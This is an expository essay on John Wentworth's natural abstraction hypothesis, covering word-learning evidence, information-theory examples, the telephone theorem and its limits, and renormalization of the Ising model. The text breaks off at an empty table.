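# Do Low-Dimensional Summaries of Physical Systems Explain Why Minds Share Concepts?

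## The argument from physics to shared concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a proposal about why different minds think in terms of the same things, such as trees, gears and temperature. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend), stated it in 2021. He argues that a physical system has an enormous number of parts, but very little of what they do affects things at a distance. Anything that has to predict the world will therefore end up tracking the same few quantities. On this view, human concepts are those quantities, and an AI system that learns to predict the same world should arrive at them too.

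The question matters for AI because people describe what they want in terms of concepts such as trees and other people, and they can direct a machine towards it only if the machine has some counterpart of those concepts. Understanding a machine in human terms also depends on these counterparts. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) points out that many methods for interpreting or steering AI models already assume that a model contains directions of internal activity that correspond to concepts.

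### Why a few examples are enough

Wentworth wanted to explain, among other things, how children guess the meaning of a new word so quickly and usually get it right. After an adult shows a child an apple and says "apple" once or twice, the child applies the word to other apples. A typical speaker of English has learned over 60,000 words by seventeen, according to *Get Your Facts Right*, a study of word learning in preschoolers. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, describe a classic 1978 experiment in which an adult pointed children towards two trays, one blue and one olive green, and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many of the children worked out from one or two such requests that "chromium" meant olive green, and about half of them still remembered the pairing some five weeks later. Children do less well when researchers test their memory for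 words learned this way, as *Prior Exposure and Toddlers’ Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* notes.

Counting the possible concepts shows why it is puzzling that minds share them. If a picture consists of two bits, each 0 or 1, there are four possible pictures and sixteen ways to sort them into apples and non-apples, because each picture can go in either group. With n bits there are 2^n pictures and 2^(2^n) ways to sort them. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth did this calculation for a one-megabyte image and got roughly 2^(2^1,000,000) possible meanings for "apple". (A megabyte is eight million bits, so the true number is even larger.) Each labelled picture rules out half of the remaining sortings, so a learner who began with all of them would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures to find the right one. The labels would not help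 with a new picture, because any picture the learner has not seen is an apple in exactly half of the remaining sortings.

Xu and Tenenbaum reach the same conclusion through probability theory. In their model, a learner scores each candidate meaning of a word by multiplying its prior probability (how plausible it was before the examples) by the probability of seeing the examples if it were correct. If a word covers K objects and a teacher picks examples from them at random, the probability of any particular n examples is 1/K^n, so narrow meanings that fit the examples score better than broad ones. If the learner starts out with every possible set of objects equally plausible, the best-scoring meaning is always the set that contains only the examples, and the learner never applies the word to anything new. To generalise, a learner must start with nearly all the prior probability on a small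 number of candidates.

People behave as though they begin that way. Xu and Tenenbaum showed adults a picture of an object, such as a Dalmatian, labelled with a made-up word such as "fep", and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 objects. After one example, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles, people chose 96% of the closest matches (other Dalmatians), 76% of the looser ones (other dogs) and 9% of the loosest (other animals). After three closely matched examples, such as three Dalmatians, the figures were 95%, 16% and 1%. The extra examples were consistent with "fep" meaning "dog", but three Dalmatians in a row would then be an odd coincidence. If there are ten times as many dogs as Dalmatians, the three examples favour the narrow meaning by a factor of a thousand. Three- and four-year-olds did much the same in the clearest version of the task, where their choice of the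 looser matches fell from 40% after one example to 6% after three. Hardly anyone of any age chose objects outside the broad category.

So the child's list of candidate meanings is short. The child must also have the list before hearing the word, and it must overlap with the adult's, or the child's quick guess would be a meaning the adult didn't intend. This fits a computer simulation in *Brain-constrained neural modeling explains fast mapping of words to meaning*, where networks modeled on regions of the human brain linked a word to a meaning after 1 to 10 learning events if they already had the concept, and after 40 to 100 if they did not.

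The word-learning evidence does little to support Wentworth's account of where the shared list comes from. *Does the public know what researchers know?* lists three families of theory about how children settle what a word refers to, based on internal rules or biases, sensitivity to what the speaker means, and general-purpose learning. None is stated in terms of information at a distance. Xu and Tenenbaum allow that the prior may be innate or acquired, and they built their model's candidate meanings from adults' judgments of similarity, which takes the human way of grouping things as given. They also suspect that adults generalize from one Dalmatian to all dogs more readily than children do (76% against 40%) because of a convention that people pick up from using words. If so, some of what adults share comes from language.

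The other obvious candidate explanation is that human children all have human brains. Comparing humans with other apes should help test this, but *Fast mapping in hominids* (Labertoniere, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) is too small to settle much. Five students came to look longer at an unfamiliar fruit when they heard its made-up name, but only when the background of the pictures stayed the same. Four gorillas and an orangutan showed no such effect. The study also tested whether apes link a human sound to a fruit, which an ape could fail to do even if it had a concept of the fruit.

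Agreement among people who never had the chance to coordinate favours an explanation in the world itself. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes groups on different continents, with different languages and customs, forming concepts for the same stable regularities. It also warns that concepts split, merge and change names as inquiry goes on. Wentworth's hypothesis is an attempt to identify these regularities and explain why a mind would be drawn to them.

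### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument has three premises, illustrated throughout with a gear in a gearbox. An iron gear of 56 grams contains about 6 × 10^23 atoms.

1. **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits in a summary much smaller than the system. The shaft at the other end of the gearbox responds to how fast the gear turns. The jitter of a single atom in the gear makes no difference there.
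2. **Human-compatibility.** Those summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. A mechanic who talks about the gear's speed is naming the very quantity that matters at a distance.
3. **Convergence.** A wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. An engineer, an alien and a neural network that all had to predict the gearbox would all come to track its rotation.

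The conclusion is that humans and machines which predict the same world use the same high-level objects.

A summary is a function of a system's detailed state that keeps some information and discards the rest. For example, the average motion of the gear's atoms around its axis is a summary. "Far away" means separated in space, time or causal steps by many intervening variables that nobody tracks. Noise in those variables wipes out the detail, and Wentworth has a proof about how this happens.

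Wentworth called abstractability and human-compatibility empirical claims. He regarded convergence as more mathematical. Ideally someone would prove theorems about which minds learn which summaries in which environments, though experiments would be needed to find out what the theorems should be. He proposed a kind of experiment for each premise. Abstractability could be tested by simulating a realistic system in low-level detail, such as a gearbox atom by atom, and measuring whether only a little information reaches distant parts. The same sort of simulation could test human-compatibility, by showing whether that information corresponds to things a person would recognise, such as separate gears with speeds. To test convergence, an experimenter would train a predictor in a simulated world whose summaries are already known, and look for them inside the trained system. The first two experiments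 require a practical way to calculate what is relevant at a distance, because the brute-force calculation has to average over every possible value of all the noisy variables in between. Wentworth's long-term aim was a general instrument for measuring abstractions, much as a thermometer measures temperature.

The strength of the claim has varied. In 2021 the hypothesis was that the summaries would be exactly the high-level concepts that humans typically use. The slides for the Topos Institute talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* use the weaker phrase "most human concepts", and in the 2022 AXRP interview Wentworth said the hypothesis could survive if some human concepts did not match the natural boundaries. He also said that his mathematics did not yet address which minds would converge. The weaker version is easier to believe, but it leaves open whether any particular concept, such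 as "justice", matches one of the summaries.

Human-compatibility and convergence together imply the conclusion without any physics. If people use the summaries, and a wide variety of minds use them too, then people and those minds use the same summaries. Even this assumes that the "wide variety" includes the AI systems people actually build. Abstractability, the premise about physics, is the reason for believing the two claims about minds. The step to examine is therefore the one from a fact about physics to a fact about what minds represent.

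*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long analysis of Wentworth's research programme, gives the reasoning meant to support that step. No mind is large enough to track everything, so every mind has to discard information, and most minds need to predict similar things. A mouse running from a cat does not need to know how each hair on the cat moves, because noise swamps any effect of the hair before it reaches the mouse. The mouse does need to know the cat's position and direction, and so does almost anything else with an interest in the cat. The crux is "almost anything else", because a flea lives among the hairs, too close for noise to swamp their effects.

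### Measuring what a summary keeps

These premises use "information" in the exact sense that Claude Shannon defined when he founded information theory. A simplified gear with only two features can illustrate it. The gear turns slowly or fast, and one particular atom in it sits to the left or right of its usual place. A distant dial responds to the gear's speed but gives the wrong reading one time in ten. The table shows the probability of each combination.

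| State of the gear | Dial reads low | Dial reads high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, atom left | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Slow, atom right | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Fast, atom left | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| Fast, atom right | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. It is the sum of p × log2(1/p) over the variable's possible values, where p is the probability of each value. The gear has four equally likely states, so its entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits, the same as two fair coin tosses. The dial has two equally likely readings, so its entropy is 1 bit.

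Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Given the full state of the gear, the dial has a 0.9 chance of one reading and a 0.1 chance of the other, so its remaining entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. The mutual information between the gear and the dial is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

If we keep only the speed, the description shrinks from 2 bits to 1 but still gives all 0.53 bits of information about the dial. Keeping only the atom's position also leaves 1 bit, but this summary is no use at a distance because it gives no information about the dial, which reads high half the time whether the atom is on the left or the right.

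The reason is conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent, given a third, if learning one doesn't help you predict the other once you know the third. The gear's full state and the dial are related, but once you know that the gear is fast, the dial reads high with probability 0.9 for either position of the atom, so the rest of the state doesn't help you predict the dial. The speed is a sufficient statistic, which is a function of the data that keeps all the information the data contain about some target. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gives the example of repeated measurements with normally distributed noise. However many there are, their mean and standard deviation contain everything relevant to estimating the thing measured.

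A sufficient summary can still be large. The complete description of the gear is also sufficient for predicting the dial, since it leaves nothing out. The physics argument requires a minimal sufficient statistic, one that you can calculate from any other sufficient statistic. In the toy gear that is the speed, because you can calculate it from the complete description but can't recover the atom's position from it.

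Suppose an observer cannot see the gear and has only two such dials, which make their errors independently. The readings agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated dials, and each gives about 0.32 bits of information about the other. To explain this, the observer may posit something unseen that drives both. A quantity posited in a model to explain what someone observes is called a latent variable. Here it is the gear's speed. Given the speed, the dials are independent, so the probability that both read high for a fast gear is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A mind that forms the concept of a gear's speed from scattered evidence is in the same position as this observer. Wentworth's later mathematics of natural latents, which addresses when one mind's concepts translate into another's, starts from latent variables.

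### Four conclusions of rising strength

People who accept "the natural abstraction hypothesis" may be accepting quite different claims. Chan, Lang and Jenner break it into graded subclaims, and four levels are enough for the question of shared concepts.

The weakest conclusion is that useful summaries exist. A few numbers about a gear are enough to predict how the shaft will move, and an engineer can predict what a computer will do from voltages at various points on its chips, without tracking the electrons. Chan, Lang and Jenner regard some version of this as uncontentious, and it is hard to see how science or engineering could work without such summaries. But this is a claim about the world, and it doesn't settle whether any mind uses them.

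A stronger conclusion is that minds draw on a common set of summaries. One mind may track a gear's speed, another its temperature and another its mass, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom. This restriction is substantial because the set leaves out nearly all the information in the gear. Two minds could still have no concept in common, because each might use different summaries from the set.

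A still stronger claim is that each summary has a single best form. A mind could track speed and temperature separately, or it could track a single number that blends them, a times the speed plus b times the temperature. Varying a and b gives a continuous range of blends, each of which keeps slightly different information. Counting bits does not by itself rule out such blends. In suitable units, a mind that stores the sum and difference of speed and temperature has exactly the same information as one that stores the two separately. Wentworth nonetheless holds that concepts are roughly discrete, so a mind may have the concept "tree" or lack it, but there is no different concept extremely close to it.

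In the discussion of the 2021 statement, one critic compared concepts to a palette of 100 colours chosen to reproduce a photograph of a dog. The best palette varies a little with the measure of error, the selection method and the angle of the dog, and concepts might vary in the same way from mind to mind. Wentworth replied that the variation is slight, because different clustering methods disagree a little about the edges of clusters but still settle on one of a few groupings rather than on a continuum between them. That reply is fair where the clusters are well separated, but whether the things people have words for are that well separated is an empirical question. The few-examples argument doesn't help much here, because two people whose boundaries for "tree" differ slightly will agree about nearly every tree they meet and will never notice the difference.

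John Maxwell, another participant in that discussion, distinguished two hypotheses. The *useful* abstraction hypothesis is that small summaries work well for a broad range of predictions. The *unique* abstraction hypothesis is that there is only one natural set of these summaries, so each phenomenon has one natural theory. Wentworth had pointed to the success of science, using the example of a sled on a slope. Billions of things might affect the sled's speed, but controlling about a dozen is enough to get the same speed each time. Maxwell accepted this as support for the useful hypothesis but thought that competing schools within a science counted against the unique one. Competing schools are weaker evidence than he suggests, since some are wrong and others may describe the same quantities in different terms. But he is right that a summary can work very well even if others work too.

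The strongest conclusion is that humans and machines use the same summaries. This requires that a common stock of sharply defined summaries exists, that both kinds of mind can learn them, and that both actually do. Chan, Lang and Jenner use the example of snow to separate the ability to learn a concept from having learned it. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but can learn it from very few examples, so they already have the ability. A machine might likewise lack some human concepts but be able to learn them quickly. People might not be able to learn all of the machine's concepts in the same way, since a larger system can track more detail than a person can. For example, a network that predicts when a gearbox will fail might track several hundred patterns of vibration that no mechanic has a word for, even though anyone could use them to calculate the speed of each gear.

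Maxwell did not believe the unique version but was still hopeful about AI. He thought a machine could learn many useful abstractions, including the human ones, and that people could then search for the ones they meant. This plan depends on having a way to check whether a concept inside a machine matches a human one, which nobody would need if the unique hypothesis were true.

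## How distance leaves only a summary

Abstractability, the premise about physics, involves a system, something distant from it and everything in between. Call the system X and the distant thing Y, and let Z stand for the variables between them that nobody tracks. A summary f(X) keeps everything relevant to Y if Y is conditionally independent of X given f(X):

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

Someone who knows only f(X) can then predict Y as well as someone who knows every detail of X. Information at a distance is the information that X gives about Y. The summary in Wentworth's premise is the smallest f(X) that satisfies the equation. This definition does not guarantee that the summary is small.

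The probabilities in the equation average over Z, so information at a distance depends on which variables go untracked. Suppose X and Z are hidden coins and Y is a report of whether they match. The chance of a match is 50% whether X shows heads or tails, so X gives no information about Y and the summary can be empty. But if somebody looks at Z, Y depends entirely on X, and the summary has to contain the whole bit.

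*Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (Wentworth, 2020) gives two examples of a summary being enough at a distance. A driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles end of the trip if she knows which highway she will arrive on and roughly when. An astronomer who wants to predict the sun's path can treat another star as a single point with a mass and a location. For planning, Wentworth adds the stricter condition that the summary must stay accurate if the driver changes her route through San Francisco, as long as she still ends up on the same highway at the same time.

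For a gas in a box, the distance is in time. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. If we treat them as tiny balls, each needs three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, or about 1.5 × 10^23 numbers for the whole gas. Let X be that list now and Y the state of the gas in an hour. An observer whose measurements are even slightly imprecise will soon have no idea where any particular molecule is. But if the box is rigid, sealed and insulated, collisions only pass energy between molecules, so the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. Those three numbers are enough to predict the temperature and pressure in an hour, and in Wentworth's account everything else about the molecules becomes irrelevant.

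A resistor illustrates the effect of distance in space. Engineers summarise it by one number, its resistance R, and calculate the voltage across it from the current through it with the formula V = IR. If the resistance is 100 ohms, a current of 0.05 amps goes with 5 volts, whatever paths the individual electrons take. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the essay that first stated the hypothesis, Wentworth argues that, given this kind of summary, the molecular motions in a resistor are independent of those in a distant part of the circuit. A fast-changing circuit needs a larger summary than a steady one, though. MIT's lecture notes *Lumped-Element Abstraction* explain that a rapid change in current can induce a voltage even along a plain wire, which an engineer then has to model as a further component, an inductor.

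### Locality, noise and chaos

Wentworth's explanation of why so little detail travels starts from locality. Physical things interact directly only with their neighbours, and no influence travels faster than light. A toaster's temperature can affect a thermometer across the room only through the air in between, one layer after another.

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth pictures these layers as nested spheres in space and time, though they can have other shapes. Each layer is a boundary called a Markov blanket. Once you know the state of the boundary, the inside gives you no further information about the outside. The boundaries order things from near to far, but they don't measure distance, because you can draw them as close together or as far apart as you like.

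Each layer also adds noise, meaning changes that an observer can't correct for. Small, unpredictable air currents near the toaster are noise to an observer who isn't tracking them. The air a metre from the toaster is cooler than the toaster, but if it is cooler by a predictable amount, the observer can correct for the difference and no information is lost.

Chaos makes the loss fast. *a primer on chaos* illustrates this with a row of evenly spaced billiard balls on a frictionless table. A player aims along the row but is off by a tiny angle Δθ. If the balls are a distance L apart, the first ball is off course by about L × Δθ when it reaches the second, so it hits the second ball off-centre and sends it away at an angle of roughly Δθ × L/2R, where R is the radius of a ball. If the balls are ten ball-widths apart, each collision multiplies the error by about ten, so an error of a billionth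 of a degree grows to about a degree in nine or ten collisions. The player's uncertainty about the total energy does not grow this way, because collisions don't change it.

*maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* also illustrates why missing a little information can make prediction nearly impossible. Take a function that turns a million input bits into one output bit, and suppose that a coin toss decided the output for each possible input. An observer who knows all but 50 of the input bits has only about 6 × 10^-16 bits of information about the output, because the 50 unknown bits leave about 10^15 possible inputs, and almost exactly half of those lead to each answer. Nearly all functions with many inputs behave like this, but functions that count votes are an exception. If a million people vote at random between two candidates, someone who has counted all but 50 of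 the votes already knows the winner for certain about 96% of the time. The laws of physics are not random functions, so this is only an analogy for chaos, but it suggests that totals and averages are good candidates for surviving noise.

The same essay argues that even a superintelligence would have to use the physicist's summary of a gas. Its instruments would also have limited precision, and chaos would soon amplify their small errors into large ones. To predict far enough ahead, it could do no better than track conserved quantities such as energy and treat the rest as random. This is the clearest case of physics leading very different minds to the same quantity.

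Wentworth's first attempt to calculate what chaos wipes out failed. In a September 2021 update, also titled *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he explains that he had hoped to approximate complicated systems with linear equations, one small region at a time, but a small region does not reveal what chaos will eventually erase. He had also worked out that information survives perfectly only in quantities that stay exactly equal, but had set this result aside because it seemed to apply only to deterministic systems. Two and a half months later, while considering a drawing of nested Markov blankets, he saw how to use it. Information about the innermost layer cannot increase as you move outwards, so it must eventually level off.

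### The telephone theorem

Wentworth published the result in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), which is named after the children's game. Players pass a message down a line, each whispering what they heard to the next. By the end the words are usually scrambled, but the message's length may survive because players pass it on fairly reliably.

The whispers form a Markov chain, a sequence of variables M₀, M₁, M₂, … in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Nested layers of air around a toaster also form one. According to the theorem, the information that Mₙ gives about M₀ approaches a fixed level as n grows. Any information that remains is in a quantity whose value is the same from one layer to the next, or differs by less and less as n grows.

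The proof takes five steps. I(M₀; Mₙ) stands for the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ.

1. Information about the start can only fall or stay the same. Once you know Mₙ, the next layer Mₙ₊₁ adds nothing about M₀, so the two layers together give exactly I(M₀; Mₙ). You can also count what they give together in the other order, as the information from Mₙ₊₁ plus whatever Mₙ adds to it. Therefore I(M₀; Mₙ) = I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) + I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁). The last term is the loss at that step, and it cannot be negative.
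2. Mutual information cannot fall below zero.
3. A sequence that never rises and has a floor must approach a limit, as long as it starts from a finite value. The loss at each step therefore shrinks towards zero.
4. Now suppose the loss at some step is exactly zero. Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the full set of probabilities for M₀ that you would assign after observing Mₙ. Observing Mₙ₊₁ as well would not change them, because it adds nothing. Since there is no loss, you would also assign the same probabilities after observing Mₙ₊₁ alone. So fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1.
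5. By definition, fₙ(Mₙ) contains everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀. All the surviving information is therefore in a quantity that is equal in the two layers.

Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. In the game, the message's length provides such a constraint if every player preserves it exactly. For the gas in a box, the layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times, and the energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same from one snapshot to the next.

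In most chains the loss never reaches exactly zero, so step 4 describes an ideal case. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner gave a rigorous version. They proved that the probabilities fₙ(Mₙ) converge to a limit, meaning that the chance of their differing from it by more than any fixed amount goes to zero as n grows.

Wentworth valued the theorem partly because it could replace brute-force averaging over all the noise in between. Finding quantities that are equal in neighbouring layers means solving equations, which can be difficult but is much more manageable. Physicists do something similar in statistical mechanics, which explains heat and pressure through the motion of molecules. They use conserved quantities to describe a gas that has settled down, and this works extremely well. In statistical mechanics the distance is always in time, whereas the theorem allows it to be in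 any direction.

### Copying a piece of string

Wentworth uses the example of copying string to show how information disappears and how it can last. Suppose you expect a piece of string to be about 100 centimetres long, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Someone cuts a copy, throws the original away, and then repeats this with each new copy. Each copy's length differs from the previous one's by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre.

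Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent errors add, so after n steps the total error has a variance of n. Your original uncertainty has a variance of 100. For normally distributed quantities, the mutual information between the original length and the latest copy is ½ log2(1 + 100/n) bits. The first copy gives 3.33 bits about the original. After 100 steps, the error is as large as your original uncertainty and the copy gives 0.5 bits. After 10,000 steps it gives about 0.007 bits, and this approaches zero as n grows.

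Now suppose that at every step someone cuts two copies of each string before throwing the original away, so that there are 2^n strings after n steps. Each string still has n errors behind it and is no more informative than before. But the errors made at a given step are independent, so they largely cancel in the average length of all the strings. The two errors from the first step add 1/2 to the variance of the average, the four from the second add 1/4, and so on, so the total stays below 1 however many steps there are.

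| Steps | Bits about the original, single chain | Bits about the original, doubling at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 2.84 | 3.53 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 3.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 3.33 |

With doubling, about 3.3 bits last for ever, and they are contained in the average. The average is the quantity the theorem predicts, because it changes less and less from one layer to the next. It typically changes by about 0.02 centimetres between the tenth and eleventh steps, and by less than a thousandth of a centimetre between the twentieth and twenty-first.

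However, the average keeps changing. The probability that two successive averages are exactly equal is zero, yet the information survives. Wentworth discusses this loophole in *The Telephone Theorem*, but leaves it out of his later summary of the result, which says that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out the omission in an appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*. Someone who read only the later summary could easily conclude that no information travels far unless some quantity is exactly equal in every layer.

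Wentworth suspects, but has not proved, that whenever an equality holds only in the limit, it comes from averaging independent errors. If he is right, that would help explain why so many useful physical quantities are averages or totals. The speed of a gear fits this pattern, since each of its atoms jitters in its own way and the jitter nearly vanishes in the average. The string example also shows how demanding "for ever" is, since it would require about 10^30 pieces of string by the hundredth step.

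### What the theorem leaves unproved

The theorem does not show that the summary is small. Suppose M₀ is a string of a million random bits, and each layer copies every bit perfectly. The information about M₀ then stays at a million bits and every layer equals the next, as the theorem requires, so the conserved summary is the whole system. Some real systems come close to this. Cells copy the roughly three billion letters of the human genome with very few errors, and a television signal can carry an entire programme across a city intact.

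Wentworth nevertheless went further for a time, writing that abstractability was "basically proven" if his proofs held up and the loopholes were not critical. He acknowledged in the same passage that he had not yet dealt with the size of the summary. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the claim is about precisely that size. They agreed that the world has good small summaries at large distances, but thought the reasons to believe this came from examples and intuition, not the theorems. They also thought readers could easily get the wrong impression, since Wentworth himself had cited the theorem as showing that distant parts interact "only via some relatively low-dimensional summary".

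In his reply, Wentworth accepted the objection and said he had been "a bit overexcited". He had assumed that there must be few equal quantities, because in physics there usually are, but in hindsight he thought this was "arguably not true in general at all". The case for abstractability therefore has to rest on measurements of real systems, because the theorem describes what kind of information survives at a distance but not how much.

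The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the surviving quantity is anything a person would recognise. Its summary, fₙ(Mₙ), is a set of probabilities about the start of the chain. You can work out those probabilities from the average length for the strings, and from the energy for a gas. Leon Lang, in a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*, wrote that he had no idea how to find such convenient stand-ins in general. His self-described "uncharitable" summary of the theorem was that, to predict M₀ from Mₙ, it is enough to keep the probabilities that Mₙ gives you for M₀, and that those probabilities eventually stop changing much because you cannot go on losing information indefinitely. He called the first point tautological. That is a fair measure of how much the theorem reveals about the world, though a little harsh on the theorem as a whole, since it is useful to know that you can search for summaries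 by looking for equal quantities.

### Finite distances

The theorem concerns what remains after infinitely many steps, and hardly anything people care about lasts that long. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that it is lost in the noise for an observer in another galaxy. It will not survive to the end of the universe either, so the limit, taken literally, would exclude Wentworth's own favourite example.

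At finite distances, the proof does guarantee that the losses across all the steps cannot add up to more than the initial information. If the first layer gives 3.33 bits about the start, at most 33 later steps can each lose a tenth of a bit or more, and all the others must lose less.

Small losses add up. In the single chain of strings, the step after the hundredth copy loses less than 0.004 bits, and the step after the ten-thousandth loses less than a millionth of a bit. All the information eventually disappears, even though the length looks almost perfectly preserved between neighbouring copies. For the same reason, a search for quantities that are nearly equal in neighbouring layers can find some that won't last.

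The single chain also exposes a problem with the exact definition of a summary. Two original strings with slightly different lengths lead to slightly different probabilities for the ten-thousandth copy. If Y is that copy, the smallest summary that satisfies P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) exactly is therefore the original length in full detail, even though only 0.007 bits of information about it reach the copy. A useful definition has to tolerate small errors, and whoever applies it has to choose how large an error to allow.

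Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest looking for plateaus, ranges of distance over which the information hardly decreases. Ideally, information about a gear's speed would have a plateau that extended across the workshop and ended well before the next galaxy. It is an open question whether the world is generally like this. They ask whether levels of description are clearly separate or shade gradually into one another. The single chain of strings has no plateau until almost no information is left.

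The same appendix sketches a newer result of Wentworth's that does not need a chain. Suppose you start with n variables that together give information about some target, and you keep removing whichever one loses the most information. The total loss cannot exceed the entropy of the target. If the target has 3 bits of entropy and there are 1,000 variables, some removal must lose no more than 0.003 bits. Since you always remove the variable that loses the most, removing any of the others at that point would have lost no more than that. The hope is that the information left at such a point corresponds to a recognisable concept, but this remains a conjecture. Wentworth agreed with his critics that the theory needed to deal with finite distances, and later said that this was harder than he had expected.

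### One target and many observers

Another difficulty, which Lang pointed out, is that the target of prediction in the theorem is always M₀, and only the layer used to predict it varies. The equal quantities are therefore summaries of distant layers that help an observer work out what happened at the start. Wentworth's hypothesis requires the reverse, a summary of a nearby system that is good for predicting many distant things. Lang thought it was unclear whether someone who wanted to predict all of those things could discard any information about the nearby system.

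The gap is easy to narrow within a single chain. If two states of M₀ lead to the same probabilities for Mₙ, they also lead to the same probabilities for Mₙ₊₁, because Mₙ₊₁ depends on M₀ only through Mₙ. A summary of the system that determines the probabilities for one layer therefore determines them for every later layer.

When information leaves a system in several directions, the summary can depend on the direction. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Wentworth for AXRP, imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that nested boundaries drawn in different directions could give different summaries. He added that one could instead consider what spreads in every direction at once, and would then find a cone of air outside the house that shares the information in the episode. But if a million antennas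 each sent a different bit, a summary that served every listener would need a million bits about the house, even though each listener needs only one.

This matters for shared concepts because different minds are, in effect, listeners in different places. If two of them receive different bits from the same house, each can have a good small summary even if the two summaries have nothing in common. Wentworth's argument works best for information that spreads widely, such as the position of a large object in daylight, which anyone nearby can see from any side.

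### Where the missing information goes

In classical physics, the motion of billiard balls is reversible. If you knew the exact position and velocity of every ball at the end, you could work out the exact state at the start, so no information disappears, however chaotic the motion is. If the layers in the telephone theorem are exact states of a perfectly isolated gas, the chain behaves like the one that copies a million bits perfectly, and the surviving summary contains as much information as the full state of the gas.

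Wentworth accepts that the motion destroys no information and attributes the loss to limits on what an observer can measure. *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* explains this using the digits of a ball's position. An observer who measures the position knows the first several digits and almost nothing about the rest. As the balls collide, later and later digits begin to affect where the balls go. The observer's original knowledge still implies a great deal about the later state, but mostly about how its leading digits relate to digits too small to measure. This is like knowing that two hidden coins match without knowing whether they show heads or tails.

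A ring of a million random bits illustrates the distinction. The ring moves round by one place at each step, and an observer can see only ten adjacent places. After ten steps, the bits the observer first read have all moved out of view, and the new reading gives no information about them. Someone who tracks the whole ring has lost no information, and the original ten bits come back into the observer's view after a million steps.

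The observer's information about the first reading therefore falls from ten bits to zero and later rises to ten again, which the first step of the proof appears to forbid. The theorem still holds, but it does not apply to the observer's readings because they do not form a Markov chain. Each new reading depends on bits the observer cannot see. The same problem can arise whenever the layers are partial measurements of a larger system, as they are when people measure a gas. To apply the theorem there, one needs a reason to think that the hidden details will not bring information about the past back into later measurements. For a gas there is a very good reason, because a return to anything like the starting arrangement would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Real boxes are also not isolated, and every collision with a molecule outside adds noise that nobody tracks.

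So the loss depends on the observer. To conclude from the physical premise that humans and machines have the same summaries available, one must also assume that they leave roughly the same variables untracked. This assumption is safe for a gas. If each collision multiplies errors by ten, an extra decimal digit of precision extends a forecast by only one collision, and an air molecule has billions of collisions every second. *The Telephone Theorem* adds that quantum uncertainty sets a limit that no instrument can overcome. The assumption is less safe for most of the things people have words for, because they mix much more slowly. A passer-by who finds a hair on a coat learns little more than its colour and length, but a forensic laboratory can sometimes work out whose it is.

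## Whether real physical systems have small summaries

The telephone theorem doesn't determine the size of the summary, but physicists can calculate how much detail matters at a distance for a few systems. The one they understand best is a simple model of a magnet.

### A magnet seen from further away

The two-dimensional Ising model represents a magnet as a square grid of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to point the same way, and heat disrupts this alignment. The probability of any arrangement is proportional to e^(KS), where S is the number of neighbouring pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, and K is larger when the magnet is colder.

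In a hot magnet, distant spins are almost independent, so a patch of spins gives almost no information about anything far away. In a cold magnet, nearly all the spins point the same way, so a single bit (mostly up or mostly down) gives most of the information a distant observer could use. Abstractability holds easily in both cases. The hard case is the critical point between them, at K of about 0.44, where patches of up and down spins come in every size and a disturbance can affect spins across the whole grid.

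The renormalization group is a method for finding which details still matter as you zoom out. In Leo Kadanoff's version, you divide the grid into blocks of 2 × 2 spins and replace each block with one spin that points the way most of the four do, breaking ties at random. You treat the result as a smaller magnet and repeat. Ten rounds reduce a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 spins, about a million, to a single spin.

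A magnet slightly above or below its critical temperature looks further from that temperature after each round. The effect of an outside magnetic field grows too. Physicists call quantities that grow in this way relevant. Most details of the forces between spins, such as a weak extra pull between diagonal neighbours, shift the critical temperature slightly, but their other effects shrink with each round. Two magnets that differ only in these irrelevant details look the same from far enough away.

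At the critical point, correlations fall with distance r as r^(−2Δ), where Δ is the scaling dimension. *Improving CFT Operators Using Machine Learning* (Oppenheim, Gazit and Ringel, 2026) gives Δ as 1/8 for the spin and 1 for the energy, which here means how well neighbouring spins agree. For weakly related quantities, mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, so it falls faster with distance.

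| Quantity | Correlation falls as | Drop in correlation from 10 to 1,000 sites | Drop in information |
|---|---|---|---|
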